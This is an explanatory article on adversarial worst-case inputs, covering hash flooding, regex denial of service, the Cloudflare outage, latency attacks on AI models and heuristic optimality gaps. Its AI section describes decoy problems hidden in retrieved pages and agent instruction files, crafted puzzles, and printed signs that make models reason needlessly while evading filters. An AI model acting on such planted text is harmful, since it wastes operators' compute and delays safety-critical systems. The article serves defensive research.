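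Multiplication alone is not enough because changing one bit of the input can affect only that bit of the product and the ones above it. The XOR step lets the upper bits affect the lower ones. It leaves 1,234 unchanged but turns 34,002 into 34,010, which would go into slot 1,242 instead of 1,234. Multiplying by $m_1$ then changes the distance between the two slots from 8 to the remainder of $8m_1$ after division by 32,768, which an attacker who doesn't know $m_1$ cannot predict.

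V8 can undo both operations. The XOR step never changes the upper 12 bits, so applying it a second time cancels it. Multiplication by an odd number also has an inverse. For example, in arithmetic modulo 16, multiplying by 11 undoes multiplying by 3, because 3 × 11 = 33, which leaves a remainder of 1. V8 calculates the inverses of its three secret numbers at startup and undoes the steps in reverse order.

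Cheung tested how well each version mixes the bits. Ideally, flipping any one input bit should flip each output bit half the time. The bias score measures deviation from this ideal on a scale from 0 (perfect mixing) to 1,000 (no mixing). The table shows the score with V8's default secrets and, for the last two versions, the results for 50 random sets of secrets.

| Version | Bias with default secrets | Mean over 50 random sets | Worst of 50 |
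|---|---|---|---|
| Original hash | 1,000 | – | – |
| XOR with a secret | 1,000 | – | – |
| Multiply and add | 797.5 | – | – |
| One round | 446.9 | – | – |
| Two rounds | 3.4 | 7.92 | 40.37 |
| Three rounds | – | 0.50 | 1.68 |

Two rounds looked good with the default secrets, but the quality varied a lot between random sets, so the engineers added a third. On four standard benchmarks, the new hash changed V8's speed by 0.2% or less, which is within the noise. Chrome leaves the new hash switched off because a slow page usually affects only its own tab, which the user can close.

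Cheung acknowledges that a low bias does not prove the hash is secure. The design relies on the attacker never seeing a hash value, whereas SipHash is meant to remain safe even if the attacker sees many. Cheung argues that network delays and varying server load make it impractical to extract secrets by timing a remote server. There is some evidence that timing can work locally. Indutny's *HashWick V8 Vulnerability* describes an attack on V8's seed that measured a Node.js server's response times, but the attacker had to be on the same machine.

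### Database indexes that predict positions

A learned index, a newer kind of data structure, depends even more heavily on ordinary inputs. It uses small statistical models to predict where a database has stored each key. Yang, Kornaropoulos and Cheng (2023), in *Algorithmic Complexity Attacks on Dynamic Learned Indexes*, attacked ALEX, a learned index that accepts new data. When part of the index becomes too slow, ALEX splits its range of keys in half, which helps only if some keys fall on each side. If an attacker inserts many copies of one key, all the copies fall on the same side and ALEX keeps splitting. The splits repeatedly double the size of an internal table, so a few hundred insertions were enough to use up all of the computer's memory.

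In another attack, Yang and colleagues inserted runs of consecutive keys that did not fit the predictions of ALEX's models. ALEX had to keep retraining the models, which reduced its operations per second by a factor of up to 1,641.

### Text patterns with too many paths

Programs often search text with regular expressions, which are patterns in a compact notation. For example, `b+c` matches one or more b's followed by a c. Many matching engines try to fit the pattern to the text by backtracking, like the search programs in the previous section.

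Some patterns fit the same text in a huge number of ways. The pattern `(b+)+c` matches one or more groups of b's followed by a c, with at least one b in each group. If the text is "bbb" with no c, the match has to fail, but a simple backtracking engine first tries every way to divide the b's into groups:

- bbb
- bb, b
- b, bb
- b, b, b

Each gap between two letters may or may not be a boundary between groups, so $n$ letters give $2^{n-1}$ divisions. Thirty b's give about 537 million, and each additional letter doubles the number. Trying these divisions is unnecessary, since `b+c` matches exactly the same texts and allows only one way to group the letters.

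An attacker who finds such a pattern in a program can stall the program with a short text, an attack that security researchers call regular-expression denial of service. In *SlowFuzz*, Petsios, Keromytis and colleagues (2017) counted more than 150 such flaws in the US National Vulnerability Database.

### The Cloudflare outage of July 2019

A slow pattern can also cause a failure without an attacker. Cloudflare relays and filters traffic for many websites. *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019) describes how one new filtering rule, meant to detect malicious code in web requests, took down most of the company's service for 27 minutes. At 13:42 UTC, an engineer released the rule to the entire network, where it used up the capacity of the processors that handled web traffic. Visitors to its customers' websites saw error pages, and Cloudflare lost about 80%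 of its traffic.

The critical part of the rule was equivalent to `.*.*=.*`, which matches any text, followed by any text, an equals sign and any text. The engine can end the first "any text" and begin the second in many places. Graham-Cumming counted 23 steps to match "x=x", 33 with two x's after the equals sign, 45 with three and 555 with twenty. These counts fit $n^2 + 7n + 15$ exactly, where $n$ is the number of x's after the equals sign, so the growth is quadratic. Cloudflare's *Making the WAF 40% faster* (2020) calls the rule's running time exponential, which the published step counts do not support.

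Matching takes longer if there is no equals sign, because the engine also tries every starting point in the text. With twenty x's and no equals sign, there are 1,771 combinations of a starting point and two end points, and the engine took 4,067 steps. With 5,000 characters, there are about 21 billion combinations. The number grows with the cube of the text's length, which is enough to overload a server even though cubic growth is much slower than exponential growth.

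Several safeguards had failed or were missing. A few weeks earlier, a Cloudflare engineer had mistakenly removed a protection against excessive processor use by regular expressions, during work to reduce the filter's processor use. The automated tests checked whether the rules blocked the right requests, but not how much computation they needed. Cloudflare released other software to a small part of the network first, but it sent filtering rules everywhere within seconds so that it could respond quickly to new threats. The engineers had meant to run this rule in a test mode that blocked no requests, but the servers still had to evaluate the pattern.

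The engineers first suspected an attack. They identified the filter as the cause at 14:00, but the outage had blocked access to their own control panel, so they could not turn the filter off until 14:07. Traffic returned to normal two minutes later. Cloudflare then restored the missing protection, inspected all 3,868 of its managed rules, and began work on performance tests and a gradual release process for new rules.

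### Matching in linear time

Cloudflare also decided to replace its matching engine with one that does not backtrack. The method goes back to a 1968 paper by Ken Thompson. The engine reads the text once and keeps a set of all the positions in the pattern that it could have reached. If two paths lead to the same position, it stores that position only once.

For `.*.*=.*` and the text "x=x", the set of possible positions in the pattern starts with the first and second `.*`. The first x doesn't change it. After the equals sign, the engine can also have reached the third `.*`. Since that `.*` can match empty text, the pattern already matches. For `(b+)+c`, every way of grouping the b's leads to the same few positions, so the engine never has to try the groupings separately. For a given pattern, the running time grows in proportion to the length of the text.

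Engines of this kind, such as Google's RE2 and Rust's standard engine, lack some features of backtracking engines. One is the backreference, which requires a later part of the text to repeat an earlier part, as in a search for doubled words. A set of positions does not record what the earlier part was, and matching patterns with backreferences is NP-hard in general. The two engines also lack lookahead, which checks the text that follows without including it in the match. Programmers who need these features have to rewrite their patterns or check the condition in separate code.

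Linear-time engines can also use a lot of memory if they store the sets of positions for reuse. Cloudflare reports that its first version needed a "staggering amount of memory", so its engineers had to build a shared cache to reduce it. After the change, average processor use stayed about the same, but the slowest requests took less time.

### Automated search for slow inputs

Programmers can look for slow inputs before an attacker finds them by using a fuzzer, a tool that runs a program on many automatically generated inputs. But most fuzzers look for crashes and favour inputs that reach new parts of the code. Slow inputs usually run the same loop many times, so these fuzzers tend to discard them.

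SlowFuzz, a tool developed by Petsios and colleagues, searches for inputs that make a program do more work. It picks an input from its collection, changes it at random, and counts roughly how many instructions the program executes. If the count is higher than before, it keeps the new input and uses it for further changes. In their example, the program is a simple version of the sorting method quicksort, which is slowest on lists that are already in order. Sorting the list 8, 5, 3, 7, 9 executes 37 lines of code. Changing the 8 to a 1 raises this to 52, so SlowFuzz keeps the new list. After more changes, it reaches a fully sorted list without any information about how quicksort works.

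The size of the slowdown depended heavily on the program. For bzip2, a widely used compression program, SlowFuzz found files of at most 250 bytes that took about 300 times as long to decompress as its early inputs. Its inputs slowed Apple's and OpenBSD's versions of quicksort by a factor of more than three, but NetBSD's version by only 8.7%.

SlowFuzz also generated regular expressions for a common backtracking engine, using only a list of symbols and no other information about their grammar. In 100 sessions, it produced 6,201 valid patterns that slowed the engine down. Of these, 78 had exponential matching times, including `(b+)+c`, and another 765 had matching times worse than quadratic. When SlowFuzz instead searched for texts that were slow to match against 25 patterns from real web filters, the slowdowns were only 8% to 25%.

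Hash collisions were harder for SlowFuzz to find. After about 40 hours, it had produced 20 collisions among 64 keys in PHP's hash table. Someone who knows that "Ez" and "FY" collide can make all 64 keys collide in a few minutes with pencil and paper. A random search gets little guidance because most small changes to a key send it to an unrelated slot. A program may still have a slow input even if a tool like SlowFuzz finds none.

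Newer tools use information about the code itself. WEDGE, which Kexin Pei and others introduced in 2025, has a language model write conditions that separate a program's slow runs from its fast ones. It inserts these conditions into the program as extra branches, which steer an ordinary fuzzer toward the slow cases because the fuzzer searches for inputs that reach new branches. For example, the model might predict that a loop will be slow if many values in a list are equal. Random changes alone could take a long time to produce such a list.

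## AI models made slow by their inputs

Some AI models take the same number of steps for every input of a given size. In others, the number of steps depends on what the image or text contains, so anyone who can influence the content can slow the model down. Security researchers call deliberately slowing a model this way a latency attack. It resembles hash flooding, but researchers usually find the slow inputs by experiment, and the slowest one they find may not be the slowest possible.

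### Where the work depends on the content

A program that finds cars and pedestrians in a camera image usually proposes several overlapping boxes for each object. A step called non-maximum suppression then removes the duplicates. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every box that overlaps it heavily, and repeats this with the best remaining box. If the boxes cluster around a few objects, each round deletes many of them and the step ends quickly. If hardly any boxes overlap, the program compares almost every pair, which takes close to $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons for $n$ boxes, as it does for $n$ colliding keys in a hash table. The formula gives 4,950 comparisons for 100 boxes and about 50 million for 10,000.

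*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a September 2026 survey by Gu, Gao and colleagues, describes an attack called Groundswell that raised the number of boxes an object detector had to process from 101 to about 19,000. The total time per image rose much less, from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds, because processing boxes is only part of the detector's work. The attack was also easy to notice, since the detector found only 18% of the objects it had found before.

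An early-exit network is designed to save time on easy images. Like other neural networks, it processes an image in layers, but if an answer partway through has a high enough confidence score, the network returns it and skips the remaining layers. Suppose the first exit takes 2 milliseconds and the full network takes 10. If 80% of images leave at the first exit and the rest go through the full network, the average is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6 milliseconds. An attacker can push the time for every image towards 10 milliseconds by keeping the early confidence scores low. At 10 milliseconds per image, a server that normally handles 278 images per second would handle only 100.

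Language models write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They stop when they produce an end marker or reach a limit chosen by the operator. According to Gu and colleagues, 1,370 of 1,455 public translation models had a limit of 500 to 600 tokens, far more than a typical translation needs. In tests on three translation systems, changing a single character or token delayed the end marker and increased the response time on an ordinary processor by 85% to 3,153%.

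Reasoning models vary even more in how many tokens they generate. Before answering, they write out intermediate steps as reasoning tokens, which many providers hide from users. A simple question may need a hundred of these tokens and a hard one tens of thousands.

### Intermediate-work amplification

In many of these attacks, the content of an ordinary-sized input causes a stage inside the system to receive many more items than usual, such as boxes, tokens or reasoning steps. Gu and colleagues call this intermediate-work amplification. They exclude flooding a server with requests and sending a very long document or a naturally hard problem.

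The amount of work each extra item adds depends on the task. In non-maximum suppression, doubling the number of boxes can quadruple the work. In text generation, the work grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, so an attacker needs a very long output to do much damage.

A test that checks only a model's answers can miss these attacks. Phantom Sponges, an attack on object detectors, adds many false boxes but preserves the original detections, so the detector still passes a test that checks only whether it found the real cars and pedestrians. A monitor could measure processing time or count the boxes, but it could also flag ordinary inputs, since a crowded street produces many boxes and a difficult maths problem needs a lot of reasoning.

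### Needless reasoning without an attacker

Reasoning models sometimes waste time on ordinary questions too. One common cause is a question that leaves out a necessary fact, such as asking for the total price of five tickets without giving the price of one. The best response is to point out the missing fact, but some models keep repeating the same reasoning as they look for an answer.

In *Inducing Overthink*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared the length of AI models' output on complete maths questions and on versions that lacked a premise. On a set of simple word problems, DeepSeek-R1's average output rose from 202 to 2,319 tokens when a premise was missing. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average fell from 455 to 380 tokens on the same set, but rose from 2,889 to 8,043 on competition problems.

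The researchers also built an attack that mixes premises and questions from different problems and keeps the combinations that produce the longest and most hesitant answers. They report that output length increased up to 26.1-fold. This figure matches the increase in DeepSeek-R1's longest output on competition problems, from 467 to 12,206 tokens. Its average output grew 24.8-fold.

Wang and colleagues also cite earlier work on AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks. In that work, some agents kept reasoning about what might happen when they could have tried an action and looked at the result.

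### Decoy problems in retrieved text

Many applications have a model read web pages or other documents before it answers. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can slow such a model down without access to the user's question. The attacker hides an unrelated problem, along with a pretext for solving it, in a page that the application is likely to retrieve. The model works through the problem in its hidden reasoning and then gives the user a normal answer. The operator of the application pays for the extra tokens.

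The problems that people find hardest don't make the best decoys. Three reasoning models used an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens on Sudoku puzzles, compared with 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The researchers suggest that long tasks with many small, checkable steps give a model more chances to find a mistake and go back.

Researchers tested nine models by adding the same kind of decoy to every document, whatever the question. Reasoning tokens increased most for o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024. On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, o1's average rose 46-fold, from 160 to 7,440 tokens, and all its answers were still correct. On FreshQA, where the model read much longer web articles, the average rose 13-fold, from 570 to 7,150. The decoy added about 7,000 tokens in both cases, and the ratios differ mainly because the SQuAD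 questions needed so little reasoning without it.

Kumar and colleagues later tested coding agents by placing decoys in the instruction files the agents load. Reasoning tokens rose from 186 to 795 for Codex, from 225 to 622 for Claude Code and from 722 to 9,175 for OpenCode. The finished programs passed all their tests. The agents also wrote files to solve the decoys, so counting only reasoning tokens understates the extra work.

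The researchers conclude that newer models are more vulnerable. Under attack, Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, used 3,900 reasoning tokens, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025. But a newer model may use more tokens on ordinary questions too, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the attack has become more effective. The evidence is better for OpenAI's models, where the increase on FreshQA was fourfold for o3-mini and sixfold for the newer GPT-5.

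### Short prompts that cause long answers

An attacker can also slow a model by sending it questions directly, without using a web page. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, trained a language model to write short, natural-sounding puzzles that cause other models to reason for a long time. During training, a small network predicted the length of the target model's response from its internal state after it had processed the puzzle. Each prediction took about 0.2 milliseconds. Measuring full responses instead would have taken longer as the puzzles improved, with response times rising from 23 to 191 seconds in one test.

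They tested the puzzles on ten models, eight of them reasoning models, including Claude 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. For puzzles of up to 256 tokens, the average response was 18,759 tokens, counting the reasoning and the answer. Model averages ranged from 2,688 tokens for Kimi-K2 to 30,924 for MiniMax-M2.

Liu and colleagues describe this as 6 to 7 times as long as the response to a benign query. Their baseline combines two sets of ordinary questions, with average responses of 1,158 and 4,267 tokens. The puzzles produced responses only 1.57 times as long as those to problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. A service whose users mostly ask hard maths questions would therefore see a much smaller increase than one that answers simple factual questions.

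The paper also gives a ratio of 286.7 between the length of the response and the length of the attacker's own prompt. This ratio doesn't measure slowdown, and it comes from a different version of the attack, in which the puzzles averaged 60 tokens.

### Robots that read signs

Some experimental robots use a vision-language model, which accepts images and text, to decide what to do next. These models can read signs, so an attacker can give them text by putting a sign in front of the camera. Han, Wu and Chen (2026) tested this in *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* on three models that had to give a one-sentence driving decision.

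The researchers used a search program to assemble texts that combine an imagined dilemma with a request for detailed reasoning. The dilemma does not match the scene, so the model goes back and forth between the text and the image before it decides. Random text of similar length had almost no effect.

Han and colleagues added four of these texts digitally to 3,000 road images. Every text slowed every model, by factors of 1.15 to 6.96. The largest slowdown was for Gemma3, the model they had used to develop the texts. The largest factor was 3.11 for Qwen3-VL and 2.24 for Kimi-VL. They also printed a sign and placed it about 2 metres from a camera on a small robotic vehicle in an office. The sign slowed Kimi-VL by a factor of 4.74 and the other two models by a factor of about 2. The experiment shows that the effect also occurs with a real camera, but it does not show that the effect causes accidents,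 because the vehicle stood still.

In one example, a response took 8.2 seconds with random text and 47.7 seconds with an attack text. Even 8.2 seconds is far too long for emergency braking. A car with a model this slow would need a separate, faster system to avoid collisions, whether or not anyone attacked it.

### Why the figures cannot be ranked

The studies measured different things under different conditions, as the table shows.

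| Test | Measure | Ordinary input | Attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues, o1 on SQuAD | Reasoning tokens | 160 | 7,440 | 46 |
| Kumar and colleagues, o1 on FreshQA | Reasoning tokens | 570 | 7,150 | 13 |
| Liu and colleagues, ten models, ordinary questions as baseline | All output tokens | about 2,700 | 18,759 | 6.9 |
| Liu and colleagues, ten models, AIME problems as baseline | All output tokens | 11,926 | 18,759 | 1.57 |
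| Han and colleagues, Kimi-VL with a printed sign | Time | – | – | 4.74 |

The attack with the highest ratio in the table, 46, produced fewer than half as many tokens as the attack with a ratio of 1.57. A ratio of token counts also cannot be compared with a ratio of times, because the time per token depends on the hardware and on how many other requests the server is handling.

Results can differ within one study. Han and colleagues found that one of their four texts slowed Gemma3 by a factor of 16.75 in a comparison on 100 images, although none had exceeded 6.96 on the full set of 3,000. The two tests used different images and averaged the results differently.

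Tests of rival attacks in the same experiment are more informative, but the results still depend on the setting. When Kumar and colleagues tried ReasoningBomb on o1 with retrieved documents, reasoning grew by a factor of only 1.12, compared with 14.6 for their own attack, OverThink. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, ReasoningBomb produced an average of 18,759 tokens, compared with 7,928 for OverThink.

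### When a slow stage misses the deadline

A large slowdown in one stage may be harmless to the system as a whole. Suppose a car's software takes 40 milliseconds to process a camera image and has to finish within 100. The detector takes 30 of the 40 milliseconds, and the tracker, which follows objects from one image to the next, takes 4. An attack that makes the tracker 10 times slower raises the total to 76 milliseconds, which is still within the limit. But an attack that makes the detector only 4 times slower raises the total to 130 milliseconds, which is too long.

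Gu and colleagues give a general formula. If the whole process normally takes time $T$, the slowed stage accounts for a share $f$ of it, and the deadline is $D$, the system misses the deadline when the stage slows down by a factor greater than

$$1 + \frac{D/T - 1}{f}.$$

In the example, $D/T$ is 2.5. The tracker's share is 0.1, so it has to become more than 16 times slower to cause a miss. The detector's share is 0.75, so it only has to become more than 3 times slower. The formula assumes that the stages run one after another and that the attack affects only one of them.

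On average, an attack called SlowTrack made the tracking stage of a camera system 453.8 times slower, but the whole system only 28.4 times slower. That slowdown still caused a crash in about 95% of simulated drives.

Delays can also build up. If the car's camera takes an image every 100 milliseconds and the software needs 116 milliseconds to process each one, every image waits 16 milliseconds longer than the one before. Unless the software skips some images, it finishes the tenth 260 milliseconds after the camera took it.

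On a shared server, the delay can affect other users. Gu and colleagues describe an attack on a system whose devices send images to a cloud server when their own model is uncertain. The attack slightly more than doubled the demand on the server. Because the server was already close to capacity, the time within which it answered 99% of other users' requests rose about tenfold.

In some systems, an attacker cannot add enough work to make the system miss its deadline. A detector can propose only a limited number of boxes, for example 25,000 in YOLOv5 and 8,000 in the newer YOLOv8. An independent evaluation of four attacks on non-maximum suppression concluded that a graphics processor can handle that many boxes well within a time limit of 100 to 500 milliseconds. On an ordinary processor, the same step could take 2 seconds with YOLOv5.

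### Limits before and after the expensive step

The most direct defence is a work budget, which limits how much computation one request can use. Unlike a detector of malicious inputs, it does not need to distinguish attacks from hard requests, but it must be applied in the right place.

A common detection program limits the number of boxes twice. Before non-maximum suppression, it keeps at most 30,000 boxes by default, which limits how many it compares. Afterwards, it passes on at most 300 by default. In the independent evaluation, lowering the second limit to 10 reduced the output under attack from between 152 and 300 boxes to between 6 and 8, but the program had already made all the comparisons before this limit applied. Gu and colleagues therefore distinguish limits on the work entering a stage from limits on the results leaving it. A limit on entering work reliably protects the stage,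 whereas a limit on results does so only if the stage stops as soon as it has produced enough.

The tracker compares each new box with each object it is already following, so 300 boxes and 20 objects need 6,000 comparisons. Limiting the number of boxes helps, but it does not limit the number of objects being followed, because false objects from earlier images can remain in the tracker's memory. SlowTrack raised the average number of objects in memory from 20.5 to 1,677.7, and it still worked when the detector could pass on at most 500 boxes per image.

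A defence called TrackShield limits both numbers before the comparisons begin, which reduced the tracking time under attack from 139.9 to 12.6 milliseconds. When it also removed suspicious objects from memory, the time fell to 6.3 milliseconds, compared with 3.3 without an attack. The defence did not restore tracking accuracy, and its developers did not test it against an attacker who adapts to it.

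Every such limit can also affect legitimate inputs. A maximum of 10 detections would discard detections of real pedestrians on a busy street. Another defence for trackers removed nearly all of the slowdown, but with one detector it kept only 42% of the boxes in ordinary images. On the shared cloud server, a limit on requests from unidentified users protected everyone else, but the server refused 52.1% of legitimate requests from unidentified users, up from 2.8%.

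### Limits on output length

In text generation, limiting the number of output tokens also limits the work a model does, because each token takes one more step of computation. The software that runs the model has to enforce this limit. An instruction to reason briefly can shorten the average response, but the model may not follow it.

Liu and colleagues simulated a server that handles one request at a time, with ReasoningBomb puzzles making up 10% of the requests. With a limit of about 32,000 tokens per response, the puzzles took up 64.3% of the computing time, and the number of ordinary requests completed per minute fell by half. With a limit of about 4,000 tokens, the puzzles took up 27.4% of the time, and the number of ordinary requests completed per minute fell by 28.5%.

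A lower token limit reduces the damage, but it also cuts off long answers to hard questions. DeepSeek-R1 used 18,136 tokens on average for an AIME problem, so a limit of 4,000 would stop a typical solution less than a quarter of the way through. The user may then pay for a response that contains no answer.

A system could instead set a limit for each request based on how difficult it seems. Kumar and colleagues suggest estimating difficulty from the user's question alone, since an attacker could write a web page that makes the task look harder than it is, but they did not test this. Han and colleagues propose a time limit for robots, after which a smaller model makes the decision. The robot then meets its deadline only if the software reserves enough time for the smaller model to run.

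### Caching and filtering

A server can store the results of processing a prompt and reuse them when the same prompt arrives again. This helps against an attacker who keeps sending one puzzle. Liu and colleagues therefore rewarded their attack model for variety, which made its puzzles much less alike. Even when a prompt is repeated, the kind of caching they consider saves only the work of reading it, which is a tiny part of the total when a 60-token puzzle leads to a 17,000-token response.

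Filters for malicious prompts have had mixed results. Liu and colleagues combined a test for unnatural text with a language model that judged whether a prompt was meant to cause excessive reasoning. The filter caught every prompt from two older attacks, which used either gibberish or very long inputs, but only 0.2% of the ReasoningBomb puzzles. Adding a second check on the first 2,000 tokens of the response raised this to 1.6%. That check also wrongly flagged 1.1% of the responses to AIME problems, which are legitimate maths questions.

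Three commercial or open-source filters also failed to flag the decoys used by Kumar and colleagues. The researchers then had a language model remove everything from the retrieved text that was irrelevant to the user's question. When they had woven the decoy into facts that the question depended on, the filtering removed the slowdown but also some of the facts, and accuracy fell to 30%, compared with 60% without an attack or a filter. With a general-purpose decoy, the reasoning was still about six times as long as normal, and none of the answers were correct. Rewording the retrieved text worked better. It eliminated the slowdown from the general-purpose decoy, with 50% accuracy, and reduced the slowdown from the woven-in decoy to 1.5 times, with 40% accuracy. Both methods require an additional model to process every document, including harmless ones.

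## Approximate answers that fall far short of the best

The hash tables and AI models in the last two sections were slow but mostly still gave correct answers. A heuristic can also finish on time and return a valid answer that is much worse than the best one. Operators often don't know the size of this difference, called the optimality gap, because measuring it means running the exact algorithm that the heuristic was supposed to replace. Mathematicians have proved an upper limit on the gap for some heuristics, but for most others, engineers have to search for inputs that make it large.

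### Cheap steps that add up to the most expensive tour

Suppose an engineer who lives in city A has to visit B, C and D once each and then fly home. Fares are the same in both directions.

| Flight | Fare |
|---|---|
| A–B | 20 |
| B–C | 30 |
| A–C | 40 |
| B–D | 50 |
| C–D | 200 |
| A–D | 300 |

The nearest-neighbour heuristic, which the delivery planner also used, always takes the cheapest flight to a city it hasn't visited. It goes from A to B for 20, to C for 30 and to D for 200, then has to fly home for 300, for a total of 550. Ignoring direction, there are only two other tours. A–C–B–D–A costs 420 and A–B–D–C–A costs 310, so the heuristic picked the worst of the three. Flying from B to C instead of D saved 20, but it left D until last, which forced the most expensive flight of all, from D to A.

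Another greedy method adds flights from cheapest to most expensive, skipping any that would give a city a third flight or close the loop before every city is included. It picks A–B and B–C, skips A–C and B–D, and ends up with the same 550 tour.

Gutin, Yeo and Zverovich proved in *Traveling Salesman Should not be Greedy* (2001) that, for any number of cities, each of the two methods returns the worst possible tour for some set of distances.

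One improvement is to run nearest neighbour from every city and keep the best tour. In the example, starting from B gives the 310 tour, but the general guarantee is very weak. With 40 cities, and distances that may depend on direction, there are 39! possible tours, or about $2 \times 10^{46}$. Gutin and colleagues showed that on some inputs the improved method returns a tour that is worse than all but 38 of the others. Some other heuristics always return a tour at least as good as 38! tours, or one in every 39.

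These results rank tours but do not measure their length, so the worst tour could be only slightly longer than the best. They also allow distances that could not occur on a map. In the example, flying from A to D through B costs 70, while the direct flight costs 300. According to Gutin and colleagues, both greedy methods perform acceptably in experiments that use straight-line distances between points on a map.

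### A guarantee for packing

Some heuristics can never fall so far short of the best answer. Bin packing is the task of fitting items of various sizes into as few equal-sized bins as possible, such as parcels into vans or programs onto servers. The first-fit heuristic takes the items in the order they arrive and puts each one in the first bin with enough room.

*Towards Safer Heuristics With XPlain* (Karimi, Pirelli and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which first-fit packs items that take up 1%, 49%, 51% and 51% of a bin. It puts the first two items together, which leaves 50% of that bin free. Neither of the 51% items fits there, and they don't fit together, so first-fit uses three bins. Two would have been enough, because the 49% item and one 51% item fill one bin, and the other two items fit in the second.

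First-fit decreasing sorts the items from largest to smallest before packing them. This solves the example but can fail on others. Suppose the bins hold 10 units and the items have sizes 4, 4, 3, 3, 3 and 3. The heuristic puts both 4s in the first bin, leaving 2 units, which is too little for any remaining item. Three of the 3s go in the second bin, and the last 3 needs a third bin. The best packing uses two bins, each with one 4 and two 3s.

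If $\mathrm{OPT}$ is the smallest possible number of bins, the number that first-fit decreasing uses is at most

$$\tfrac{11}{9}\,\mathrm{OPT} + \tfrac{6}{9},$$

which is the bound in Li, Han and colleagues (2014), *Tight absolute bound for first fit decreasing bin-packing*. If 90 vans are enough for a set of parcels, the heuristic never uses more than 110. Without sorting, the limit is higher. Dósa and Sgall (2013), in *First Fit bin packing*, proved that first-fit uses at most 1.7 times the smallest possible number of bins, which would be 153 vans.

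First-fit decreasing is guaranteed to use at most about 22% more vans than necessary, plus one, for any set of parcels, including one that an attacker designs. An operator who can afford the extra vans can use it without studying the parcels. But the guarantee does not show how many vans an ordinary day will need or which sets of parcels pack badly.

The limit of 11/9 also applies only if the real task matches the mathematical one. Sorting requires knowing all the items in advance, so a data centre that has to place each program as it arrives can rely only on the weaker limit for first-fit. The 11/9 limit also assumes that each item has a single size, whereas a program on a server needs both memory and processor time.

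Most heuristics have no useful guarantee, partly because each one needs its own proof. The first proof of the 11/9 limit, in 1973, took more than 100 pages, and mathematicians needed more than 30 years to find the exact constant to add to the limit.

### Demand pinning

Microsoft used a heuristic without a known guarantee in the network that connects its data centres. Software in such a network has to choose paths for the data to be sent between sites, so that the network carries as much data as possible without exceeding the capacity of any link. The exact method calculates all the paths together, which is slow on a large network.

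Demand pinning saves time by sending every demand at or below a threshold along its shortest path. An optimiser then finds the best routes for the larger demands using the remaining capacity. If many demands are small, the optimiser has a much smaller problem to solve.

*Finding Adversarial Inputs for Heuristics using Multi-level Optimization* (Namyar, Arzani and colleagues, 2023) shows how pinning can go wrong in a network of five sites. The links from site 1 to site 2 and from site 2 to site 3 can each carry 100 units. A detour from site 1 to site 3 through sites 4 and 5 can carry 50. The pinning threshold is also 50.

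| Demand | Amount | Carried with demand pinning | Carried with the best routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 3 | 50 | 50, through site 2 | 50, through sites 4 and 5 |
| From 1 to 2 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| From 2 to 3 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 250 | 150 | 250 |

The demand from site 1 to site 3 is small enough that the heuristic pins it to its shortest path, which goes through site 2. This takes up half of each main link and leaves the detour empty, so each of the large demands gets only 50 units. The network carries 150 units in total, 40% less than with the best routing.

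Without the demand from 1 to 3, the network would have carried 200 units, so adding that demand of 50 reduced the total by 50. A demand of 51 would have been above the threshold, so the optimiser would have handled all three demands together and the network would have carried 250 units.

The loss depends on the length of the pinned path. Each unit sent from 1 to 3 crosses two full links, so it displaces two units of other traffic. On a path with five full links, a unit could displace five.

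No link in the example carries more than its capacity, so a test that checks only capacities accepts the routing. The operator has to drop or delay the remaining data, or pay for enough spare capacity to carry it.

### How MetaOpt searches for a bad input

Engineers often test a heuristic on cases they have designed themselves. They can miss a problem if nobody thinks of the right case, as MIT News' *Method for stress-testing cloud computing algorithms helps avoid network failures* points out. MetaOpt, the tool that Namyar and colleagues developed, instead searches for the input with the largest gap:

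$$\max_{I \in \mathcal{X}} \; \bigl[\mathrm{OPT}(I) - H(I)\bigr].$$

In the network problem, the input $I$ is a list of demands, $\mathrm{OPT}(I)$ is the most traffic any routing could carry, and $H(I)$ is the traffic carried with the heuristic. The set $\mathcal{X}$ contains the inputs the engineer considers possible. Microsoft's *MetaOpt* compares this to a game in which a leader picks the input and two followers, the heuristic and the exact method, each respond as well as they can.

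Both $\mathrm{OPT}(I)$ and $H(I)$ are results of optimisation, and standard solvers do not accept one optimisation inside another, so MetaOpt has to rewrite the whole task as a single problem.

$\mathrm{OPT}(I)$ is easy to handle because maximizing the gap already makes it as large as possible. But maximizing the gap also pushes $H(I)$ as low as possible. If the rules required only that the heuristic's routing stay within capacity, the solver could report a huge gap by choosing a routing that carries nothing, which the real heuristic would never produce. MetaOpt therefore adds conditions that only the heuristic's true result can satisfy.

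A single link with capacity 100 and a demand of $d$ shows how one version of this works. The traffic $f$ should be the smaller of $d$ and 100. MetaOpt requires $f$ to be no greater than either number and adds two weights, $y$ and $z$, which are at least zero and sum to 1. It then requires

$$f = y\,d + z \cdot 100.$$

The right-hand side is a weighted average of $d$ and 100, so it cannot be less than the smaller of the two. Since $f$ cannot be greater than the smaller of $d$ and 100, it must equal that value. For a demand of 60, the only solution is $y = 1$, $z = 0$ and $f = 60$. The same idea, called duality, works for a network with many links and demands.

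The solver must choose both $y$ and $d$, and multiplying two unknowns makes the problem slow to solve. MetaOpt can avoid this by limiting each demand to a few values. For demand pinning, these are zero, the threshold and the largest permitted demand. On B4, a 12-site network that Google built, this changed the gap by only 4% compared with the exact version.

For large networks, MetaOpt also divides the sites into clusters. It searches for demands within each cluster that widen the gap, holds those demands constant, and then searches for demands between pairs of clusters that widen the gap further.

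### Results on larger networks

Namyar and colleagues tested demand pinning on five networks, with a threshold of 5% of the average link capacity. They also tested POP, a heuristic that randomly divides the demands into groups, gives each group an equal share of every link, and solves the groups separately. The table shows the largest gaps that MetaOpt found.

| Network | Sites | Demand pinning | POP |
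|---|---|---|---|
| Cogentco | 197 | 33.9% | 20.76% |
| Uninett2010 | 74 | 28.4% | 20.15% |
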